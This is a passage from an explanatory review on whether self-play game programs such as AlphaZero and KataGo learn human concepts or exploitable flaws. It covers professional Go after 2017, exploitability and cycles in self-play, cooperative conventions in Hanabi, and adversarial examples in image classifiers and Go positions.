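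White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points of material for 6. Most queen sacrifices lead to checkmate or win the material back within a few moves, but here White keeps developing pieces. Schut and colleagues explain that White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and that White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this, but doing it to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits take so long to appear may be new.

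This explanation is easier to test than a strange move on its own. If it is right, the whole plan depends on one pawn, so a player or program independent of AlphaZero could play out both versions and check whether the pawn matters that much.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, and five moves later offers a pawn on b4, close to its own king on b1. The grandmaster, who called this pawn advance "not natural", had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

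The researchers describe the common idea as using tactical threats for long-term gains, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions share. The vector assigns a number to every position, but nobody has managed to put into words how that number depends on the board. The researchers had expected this difficulty, so they taught by example.

### Professional Go after 2017

Professional Go offers a much larger test, because more than a thousand professionals could study with the new programs but had to play each other without them, since tournaments forbid computer help. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to February 2017, when an update to the program Leela first gave the public access to superhuman Go. Leela used an approach like that of the original AlphaGo, which had first learned from human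 games. Leela Zero, which used AlphaGo Zero's method, followed a few months later. The earliest changes in human play may therefore have come partly from programs that had not learned from self-play alone.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to compare the estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

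Choi and colleagues measured the improvement over a shorter period, from 2015 to 2019, using the first 30 moves of 24,973 games. For each player's 15 moves in a game, they calculated

quality = (1/15) Σ (chance of winning after the player's move − chance after the program's best move)

A player who matched the program on 14 moves and lost 30 percentage points on a fifteenth would score −2. The average was −2.47 before Leela's update and rose by 0.756 afterwards, closing 30.5% of the gap with the program. Move quality had been rising slightly before 2017, but the trend then became about 17 times steeper.

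Both studies used a self-play program to score professionals' moves, KataGo in one and Leela Zero in the other. If professionals had copied a mistaken idea that was also built into the scoring program, their scores would have gone up. Choi and colleagues provide a partial check, because they found that moves the program scored higher also led to more wins in games between people. At least some of what the program rated highly therefore worked against opponents who did not have its network.

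#### Corner sequences

Ideas have moved from programs to people most clearly in the corners of the Go board, where AlphaGo Zero had ended up with sequences unknown to humans. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where a fight developed, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. The patterns that had dominated before 2017 quickly fell out of use. Four of the five most common patterns after 2017 had previously been rare. The most common had almost never been played, and its share rose to 18.7%.

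The new patterns also displaced many others. The share of play taken up by the four most popular patterns rose from 8–13% in a typical year before 2017 to 37%. The sum of the squared shares of all patterns, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from about 200 equally common patterns to 20.

These changes are good evidence that the new corner patterns aren't tricks against one network. Professionals play for large prizes, so they have reason to refute a pattern that puts one side at a disadvantage. Yet by 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of players. The evidence is weaker because opponents prepare with the same kind of program. If the program's evaluation of a pattern is wrong, both players may trust the pattern and not look for a refutation.

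#### How much really changed

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers a longer period and finds a much smaller effect. Beheim grouped 118,348 human games, played between 1600 and 2024, by their first two moves and measured how far each year's mix of openings differed from the previous year's. The difference spiked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The spike was modest compared with the change in the early twentieth century, when young Japanese professionals overturned centuries of opening theory. Even when comparing the first 50 moves, Beheim found no new family of openings after AlphaGo.

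The measure compares neighbouring years, so its fall after 2018 could mean that players settled into new habits rather than returned to their old openings. But no new families of openings appeared, so machine play has turned out to be less alien than it might have been. Beheim concludes that people had already found the broad shape of good openings and that the programs improved the details. Players in 1916 might well have found AlphaGo's openings more shocking than players in 2016 did.

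This doesn't contradict the corner results, because two games can begin with the same two moves and then use different corner sequences. It also fits an older trend. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero over the past 300 years of games, with a steep rise from 2017. People were apparently moving toward those choices long before they could copy them from a machine.

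### Did players learn ideas or memorise moves?

Go players have always memorised joseki (standard corner sequences), and professionals may simply have replaced old sequences with new ones from a computer. This hardly affects whether the moves are sound, since a memorised sequence that works against an opponent other than the program doesn't depend on the program's flaws. But it matters a great deal for whether people have learned the program's concepts, because a player can memorise a sequence without understanding it.

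Some evidence suggests memorisation. Choi and colleagues found the strongest effect early in the game, where preparation helps most. They also found that players under 27 gained more than older ones. The younger group's extra gain was 3.1 percentage points in matching the program's first choice, 2.5 points for its top three choices, and 1.8 for its top five. Part of the gain must therefore have come from replacing moves that were already in the top five with the program's first choice. Players who had memorised the first choice would show this pattern, but players with better judgement could show it too. The study of corner patterns found that professionals now spend less time on these sequences and more on the later game, as they would if they had prepared the moves at home.

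Choi and colleagues argue that understanding still plays a part. The programs show which move is better but not why, and the best players adopted the new patterns most, presumably because they could work out how to continue. This is plausible, but the same team also found that move quality improved more among less skilled professionals. Those players had more room to improve, and the best players may have changed their openings faster just because they studied more.

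The rise in new moves that Shin and colleagues found fits either account, because a move counts as new whether the player made it after grasping a new principle or was the first to copy it from a screen.

*Computers and Chess Masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues that helps show whether the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes other explanations, such as a generally stronger generation of players, less likely. The experiment doesn't show whether the players with access memorized the programs' moves or understood them, because the soldiers had no chance to do either.

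The grandmaster study does better on this point, despite its small size. The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not have solved them by remembering AlphaZero's earlier solutions, and they still found almost twice as many answers as before. A similar test in Go would give professionals positions in which the opponent has just played a move outside every known sequence, and compare players who have studied with a program to those who haven't.

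## Whether self-play rewards exploiting an opponent's errors

In self-play, the opponent has every flaw that the program has. Training favours whatever wins, so it should reward tricks that work only against that network. But the program also trains on the losses of the side that the trick beat, which tends to correct the flaw.

### What happens to a trick during training

Suppose an attacker's trick leads to a position that the value network rates at v = +0.5 for the defender, but the defender loses 80% of the games that reach it (the figures are invented). The defender's average result is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so training on these games lowers v from +0.5 toward −0.6. As v falls for the defender, it rises for the attacker, so the program plays the trick more often for a while. More training games then contain the trick, which speeds up the correction. Once v is accurate, the defender's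 search avoids the position and the trick stops winning.

The program has to find the exploit first, though. Both sides use the same value network, so the attacker's search initially rates the position at −0.5 and avoids it. The attacker will usually reach it only through random noise in training, or when the search goes deep enough to correct the network's error.

Whether self-play corrects an error also depends on how often the position comes up. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games. A kind of position that arose in 1 game in 100 would have appeared in 49,000 of them, while one that arose in 1 game in a million would have appeared in about five, which is probably too few to correct an error. The network also uses the same weights for every position, so later training on ordinary positions can undo what it learned from rare ones.

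Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe an apparent case of this. They trained a Go program by AlphaZero's method, then trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full. When both sides then passed, the program lost, although its value network had predicted a certain win. Their best guess is that self-play had produced boards like this only at the very start of training, and that the network had since forgotten that they lose. More search didn't always help. In one instance it lowered the estimated chance of winning after a pass to 0.23, but the search had already visited passing so often that the program passed anyway.

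The flaw comes partly from the scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win, but most computer Go software leaves them on the board.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues could train an opponent to exploit their program when it had trained for 50,000 steps, but not when it had trained for 100,000 or more. This is consistent with training first removing the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit. The later program may still have had flaws, because an opponent that never wins has little to learn from.

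### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a player could lose to the best possible opponent. The first step is to calculate, for each player i,

δᵢ = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ))

Here πᵢ is the player's strategy and b(πᵢ) is the best response to it, meaning the opposing strategy that gives player i the worst expected result. The term vᵢ* is the result player i would get if both sides played perfectly, so δᵢ is what the player's flaws can cost. For two players,

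exploitability = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play by both sides gives each an average score of 0. Suppose both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins 50% of the time and loses 25%. A player facing that response loses an average of 0.25 points a game, so δ is 0.25 for each player, and the exploitability is also 0.25. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

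A player with zero exploitability can't be beaten on average, but it doesn't necessarily punish bad play. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. So even perfect self-play, which would make a player hard to trick, wouldn't necessarily make it good at tricking others.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, because the best response depends on a game with around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Any opponent that researchers train gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The measure is also crude for games like chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit.

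### Rock, paper, scissors

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if, whenever strategy A beats strategy B and B beats C, A also beats C. A game is non-transitive if this fails for at least one set of three strategies, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, the standard example.

In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest opponent cycles without improving. If it starts with rock, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one but loses every game to the right reply, so exploitability stays at 1.

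In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown published in 1951, the learner replies to the average of all past choices instead of the latest one. If it starts with rock and repeats its last choice whenever two replies are equally good, it plays rock once, then paper three times, then scissors six times. The average is now 10% rock, 30% paper and 60% scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it gains 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 a game against this average, more than any other reply, and the learner switches back to rock.

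| Choices so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain of the best reply to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 0.30 |
| 109 | 25.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 0.083 |
| 1,054 | 30.8% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 0.026 |
| 12,016 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 0.0075 |

The average of the learner's choices approaches one third each for rock, paper and scissors, and the exploitability of that average approaches zero. The individual choices never converge, however. The learner still plays long runs of rock, then paper, then scissors, and its latest choice is as exploitable as ever.

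### What the convergence results assume

Self-play seems less likely to cycle in chess and Go than in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. In games with hidden information, it can cycle instead.

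Proofs of this kind apply to an idealised learner, which typically stores a separate value for every position, returns to every position as often as necessary, and finds exact best replies. Such a learner corrects its errors near the end of the game first, which makes the values of earlier positions reliable, and so on back to the opening move.

A deep network meets none of these conditions. At roughly 200 moves each, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million self-play games contain about a billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. The network has to generalize to the rest from similar positions. Each training step also moves it only slightly toward a better reply, and developers keep one late network rather than an average over all the earlier ones.

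So the proofs don't rule out serious flaws in a real program. Superhuman strength doesn't rule them out either, because exploitability depends on how the program does against the opponent best able to beat it.

### Do strong players still form cycles?

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue that self-play relies on transitivity, meaning that a version that beats the previous one has improved in general. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game, viewed as a table of who beats whom, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and that ratings can describe only the transitive part.

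For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If a player's advantage over another is its win rate minus 0.5, A has an advantage of 0.4 over B and −0.1 over C, and B has an advantage of 0.4 over C. Averaging each player's advantages over all three players (with 0 against itself) gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The differences between these ratings predict advantages of 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. Subtracting these predictions from the real advantages leaves a pure cycle, in which A has an advantage of 0.3 over B, B has 0.3 over C, and C has 0.3 over A. Someone who saw only the ratings would expect A to win 70% of its games against C, but it wins 40%.

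Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play in games with very strong cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. The final self-play agent did worse than populations of agents trained against mixtures of earlier agents. But the researchers chose these games for their cycles, and they accept that self-play works well in chess and Go.

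Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that in games people play for fun, cycles are common among mediocre players and become rarer as players approach the highest skill levels. They compare such a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that skill level.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, players use their early moves on one half of the board to encode an identity number. Each pair then looks up in a table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can assign the wins in any pattern, including one that puts all the players in a single cycle. Sensible people don't play this way, so we can learn little from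 the proof about strong players.

Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games experimentally, in most cases by generating about 1,000 players with different search depths and random choices, including some that tried to lose. Groups of strategies that counter one another were largest at middling skill and shrank toward the top. In simulated training, a learner that had to beat only a few past opponents cycled through strategies. With a large enough population of opponents, training nearly always reached the best strategy.

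The Go players in this sample used a 3-by-3 board, and a sample of ordinary search programs is unlikely to include a player built to beat one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues trained such a player against KataGo. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat, so the three form a cycle in full-size Go.

Cycles may still disappear close to perfect play, and in Go they must, because a perfect strategy never does worse than the result that perfect play guarantees. But a program can be far stronger than any human and still be far from perfect, so the spinning top offers little reassurance about existing programs.

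### Exploiters in AlphaStar

If the problem is that the opponent shares the program's flaws, one remedy is to train opponents that don't. DeepMind did this for AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Alongside its main agents, DeepMind trained agents called exploiters to find and attack weaknesses in the others. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player. The main agents trained against the exploiters as well as each other, so they lost games because of weaknesses that would almost never come up in ordinary self-play.

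Czarnecki and colleagues see training against exploiters as a deliberate attempt to cover the game's cycles. It covers only what the exploiters find, and each exploiter is itself a network that plays a limited number of games. Balduzzi and colleagues mention another way that training with a population can fail. If every agent has its own weakness, the population can fill with specialists that each beat one opponent and from which the others learn nothing general. Training on known attacks doesn't always work either, as Wang and colleagues found with versions of KataGo trained to resist their attacks.

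### Measuring when plain self-play cycles

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared plain self-play with a version that pulls the program toward the running average of its own past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play ended with an exploitability of 1.999 out of a maximum of 2, summed over both players. Fictitious play reached 0.025, and the running-average method reached 0.0003.

Savcı then trained small networks on four board games, without search. After training, Savcı fixed each network and trained a new opponent to beat it. The table shows how often that opponent won, so lower numbers are better.

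| Game | Plain self-play | With the running average |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi (a small version of shogi) | 25% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 92% |

In Animal Shogi, plain self-play became steadily harder to exploit, with the opponent's win rate falling from 52% to 28% during training. It also beat the running-average version head to head. In Connect Four and Othello, the opponent's win rate stayed high throughout training. Savcı concludes that the running average helps when plain self-play cycles but hinders learning when plain self-play converges. In Hex, no method learned to play robustly, so the comparison provides little evidence.

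All four games have perfect information, so convergence is provable in the ideal case. Real training still failed to converge in at least two of them. The evidence that it cycled is less direct, because the win rate would also stay high if the network had simply stopped improving. Playing saved versions against each other would settle this by showing whether some version A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These networks were also tiny compared with AlphaZero's and used no search, so the results don't show how often a full-size Go program cycles.

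### Private conventions in cooperative games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent has no reason to follow a private convention, and if a program relies on one, the opponent wins by breaking it. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable in these games, so two perfect players from separate training runs could play each other without either doing worse than it did against itself.

Neither point holds when the players share a goal. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same one, and each gets 1 point for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained together settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. Two players from separate training runs have usually settled on different levers, and match only one time in nine. Strangers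 who can't talk beforehand should both choose the 0.9 lever, but self-play never learns to choose it.

The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players cooperate to play cards in the right order, for up to 25 points, but each sees only the other players' cards. They exchange information through a limited supply of hints about colour or number, so a good team must agree on what a hint implies. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, self-play programs averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with programs from separate training runs. One program used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card".

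Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the two players' colours during training so that they can't attach a secret meaning to any one colour. Across games with 20 different people, a program trained this way averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for a leading self-play program.

Researchers have since made agents from separate training runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but this alone hasn't made them compatible with human conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with a bot that follows conventions human players use.

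| Training method | Same run | Separate runs | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Self-play that encourages more random moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Self-play guided by written human conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

In the last method, the language model GPT-6 Astra used a description of the human conventions to write a program that follows them. Self-play then continued as usual, with a penalty for departing from that program's moves. The resulting network played well with the bot, whereas networks trained without the program scored under 5 points with it, even though they coordinated almost perfectly with one another.

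Human players depend on such conventions. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculated how often played cards should fail if players used only the literal content of the hints and the cards they could see. Cards played by human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this. The games came from a website whose users publish a system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

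### How far the rediscovery of human strategy should extend

These results suggest that self-play is most likely to rediscover human ideas in zero-sum games, when one option is clearly better and the situation comes up constantly. The value of a rook in chess is an example, since a program that misjudges it loses games throughout training.

When several options are equally good, chance can determine which one self-play learns, as apparently happened when different AlphaZero training runs favored different replies to the Ruy Lopez. This does no harm in chess, because either reply works against any opponent. In Hanabi, a similar mismatch between partners ruins the game, and there is no reason to expect self-play to arrive at the human convention. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, expect the same of language. Programs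 that learn to communicate only with each other would probably drift away from human language, because they could use many other codes that work as well.

AlphaGo Zero's joseki and AlphaZero's openings come from the start of the game, which every training game passes through. Their agreement with human play is therefore poor evidence about positions that self-play hardly ever reaches, even ones a person would find easy. Training a second network from scratch may not reveal weaknesses in those positions either, because it is likely to visit much the same positions as the first.

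## Small input changes that fool networks, in images and on game boards

A network can also fail on an input that is almost identical to one it handles well. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered this in image classifiers, which are networks that name the object in a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they made classifiers mislabel pictures by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The term now covers any input changed in a way that should not matter but makes a network give a wrong answer. Researchers later looked for adversarial examples in Go programs, but first they had to decide which changes to a board should not matter.

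### Changes too small to see

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image in every network they studied. In one set of examples, the classifier AlexNet labelled all the altered images "ostrich".

Random changes of the same size do far less harm. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, targeted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors weren't all caused by the details of one training run.

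Researchers now usually set a limit on the change, δ, in advance:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. If ε is 1/255, no pixel value moves by more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to find a harmful change within the limit, the fast gradient sign method:

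δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each number in the image, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The method moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of how strongly that number affects it. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but it changes the weights to lower the loss, while the attack changes only the image to raise it.

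With an ε of 0.25, people can still easily read the altered handwritten digits, but a network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

#### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show why this works. Suppose one calculates a score w·x + b for a colour photograph and converts it to a probability that the photograph shows a cat, using σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains n = 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the score for a picture of a dog is −2, so the probability of "cat" is 12%. (The weights and the score are invented.)

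An attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. But all 150,528 changes push in the same direction:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 5.9

The score rises from −2 to 3.9, which raises the probability of "cat" from 12% to 98%. If the attacker had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.015.

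If each of an image's n numbers changes by ε in the direction that raises a linear model's score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. An image with more numbers is therefore easier to attack with the same ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable in the same way because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

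The linear explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in random directions, the opposite of what that explanation assumes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that researchers still have no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples. They suggest that networks represent more features than they have dimensions to keep separate, so the features overlap and an attacker can add up many small overlaps. In their toy models, more overlap made a network easier to attack, and training it to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only how resistance to attacks affected overlap, and they could measure overlap only indirectly.

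### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, although people can't see or interpret them. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with ears and tails. On this account, adversarial examples often result from the network's use of these patterns rather than from a malfunction.

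They define a feature f as any function from an image to a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over all images. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

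Their main experiment tests whether such features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph and alter the photograph slightly until the classifier gives that answer.
3. Label the altered photograph with the target class. A person would see a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network only on these photographs, then test it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

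When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. In a stricter version, every photograph from a given class received the same wrong label, and the new network still got 43.7% right. If it had learned from what people see in the pictures, it would have mislabeled nearly every test photograph, so most of its correct answers must have come from the tiny changes.

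Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled one network while leaving ten others unaffected. These changes succeeded 98.6% of the time against the intended network but only 0.8% of the time against a newly trained one, where a standard attack succeeded 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter experiment with these changes, the resulting network got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% with the standard attack. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They added that a new network learned nothing from the changes that failed to transfer, as they would expect from their account.

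Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how real these features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made images that contained only non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways. On one dataset, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with normal images. A network that learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached only 7.4%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

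Any one of these changes looks like noise to people, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes from many networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

This makes the choice between human concepts and exploitable flaws less clear-cut. A pattern can be reliable throughout the training data and still fail when someone deliberately tries to break it. The same could happen with self-play if a board pattern predicts the winner in the program's own games but not in games against an opponent who creates the pattern on purpose.

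### Image robustness in 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network to its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against their own quick attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Under a standard set of strong attacks with an ε of 8/255, the robust model's accuracy fell to 75.28%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on normal photographs and 46.7% under attack, even though ε was only 4/255. Adversarial training has made networks much harder to fool, but it has not solved the problem, and it lowers accuracy on normal photographs.

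Even robust networks don't necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that each made two robust classifiers confidently choose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers in the study matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time.

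The classifiers' low scores are partly a result of the test's design. In each trial, the two classifiers disagreed and people had to pick one of their answers, so exactly one classifier matched the person and the average had to be 50%. The scores do show that none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison is between people and 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

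### From pixels to stones

On a game board, the change has to leave the right move the same. The definition for images, which requires an imperceptible change, doesn't carry over because a point on a Go board is empty, black or white. An attacker can't change it by 1/255, and anyone can see an added stone. Limiting the number of added stones wouldn't ensure that the right move stays the same, because one stone in the path of a ladder can decide a game.

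It is also harder for people to identify the right move in Go than to say what a photograph shows, because a strong program may play a better move than the one they prefer.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, a paper from 2022, addressed both problems. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour, without changing whose turn it was. A strong "examiner", KataGo with 800 visits per move, checked that the stones were irrelevant:

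- The chance of winning could change by at most 10 percentage points.
- Each added stone also had to pass this test by itself, so that playing it was worth about as much as passing.
- Each stone had to lie inside territory that already belonged to one player, where people can usually see quickly that it achieves nothing.

The added stones might mislead the examiner too, so the researchers made it consider the move it had chosen on the original board.

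They then tested a weaker player, such as KataGo with fewer visits. A position counted as an adversarial example if the player chose a good move on the original board but, on the altered one, chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The original move also had to remain good after the change, and the new move had to be bad on both boards. For example, suppose the examiner gives Black an 80% chance of winning before the change and 76% after it. If KataGo, playing Black, then chooses a move that reduces this to 20%, the drop is large enough to qualify. The 10-point limit for an "irrelevant" change is loose, but it is small compared with a 50-point loss.

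#### The results

In one position, Black's best move was E1, which kills a group of white stones. After the researchers added stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 visits played E11 instead, saving four black stones but giving up a much larger gain. The added stones lowered the policy network's probability for E1 so much that a 50-visit search couldn't discover how good the move was.

The table shows how KataGo did on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. A result with one visit comes from the network alone.

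| Visits per move | Losing move, one added stone | Losing move, up to two added stones | Badly wrong estimate of who will win, up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

Lan and colleagues write in summary that two meaningless stones made KataGo with 50 visits play a losing move in 58% of the games, but their detailed results show that it did so in 68% (13 games). The 58% (11 games) is the share in which KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning was off by at least 50 points.

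Both figures count a game as soon as the search finds one failure, so they don't measure how often KataGo fails on a random altered position. Lan and colleagues had an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game to search. Fifty visits is also very little search. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 4,096 visits per move, the strongest KataGo network at the time of their study was already much stronger than the best human players. The results show that KataGo can make absurd mistakes when it searches little, but not that it makes them at full strength.

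Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without search, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI each played a losing move in at least 96% of the games tested, compared with 92% for KataGo.

#### What amateurs made of the examples

Three amateur players, ranging from fairly experienced to strong, judged 100 randomly selected examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the other 10% after more thought and discussion.

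The amateurs also judged whether the program's new move was a mistake. They recognised the mistake every time when the program had used no search, but in only 70% of cases when it had, because search tends to eliminate obvious blunders and leave subtler ones. They could also see the move the program had chosen on the original board, which is a strong hint. The study shows that people can confirm these mistakes, but not that they would have found the right move by themselves.

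Lan and colleagues also tested their attack on the related game NoGo, using a weak conventional program as the judge instead of people. The program under attack had won all 1,000 of its games against this judge, but in 10 of 20 games the attack found a position where its network made a mistake that the judge could identify.

#### The missing history

KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the current board. Wang and colleagues object that Lan and colleagues' positions therefore come with an unrealistic history, in which KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. When two stones are added, one of them is KataGo's wasted move. When one is added, either KataGo played it, or the opponent played it and KataGo passed. Wang and colleagues also argue that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

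Lan and colleagues found that many of the attacks succeed because the network relies too much on the last move. In the E1 example, the network finds the right move even without search if the history ends with a white stone at E3 instead of the added stones. The researchers then averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves. This reduced the attack's success rate against the network alone from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

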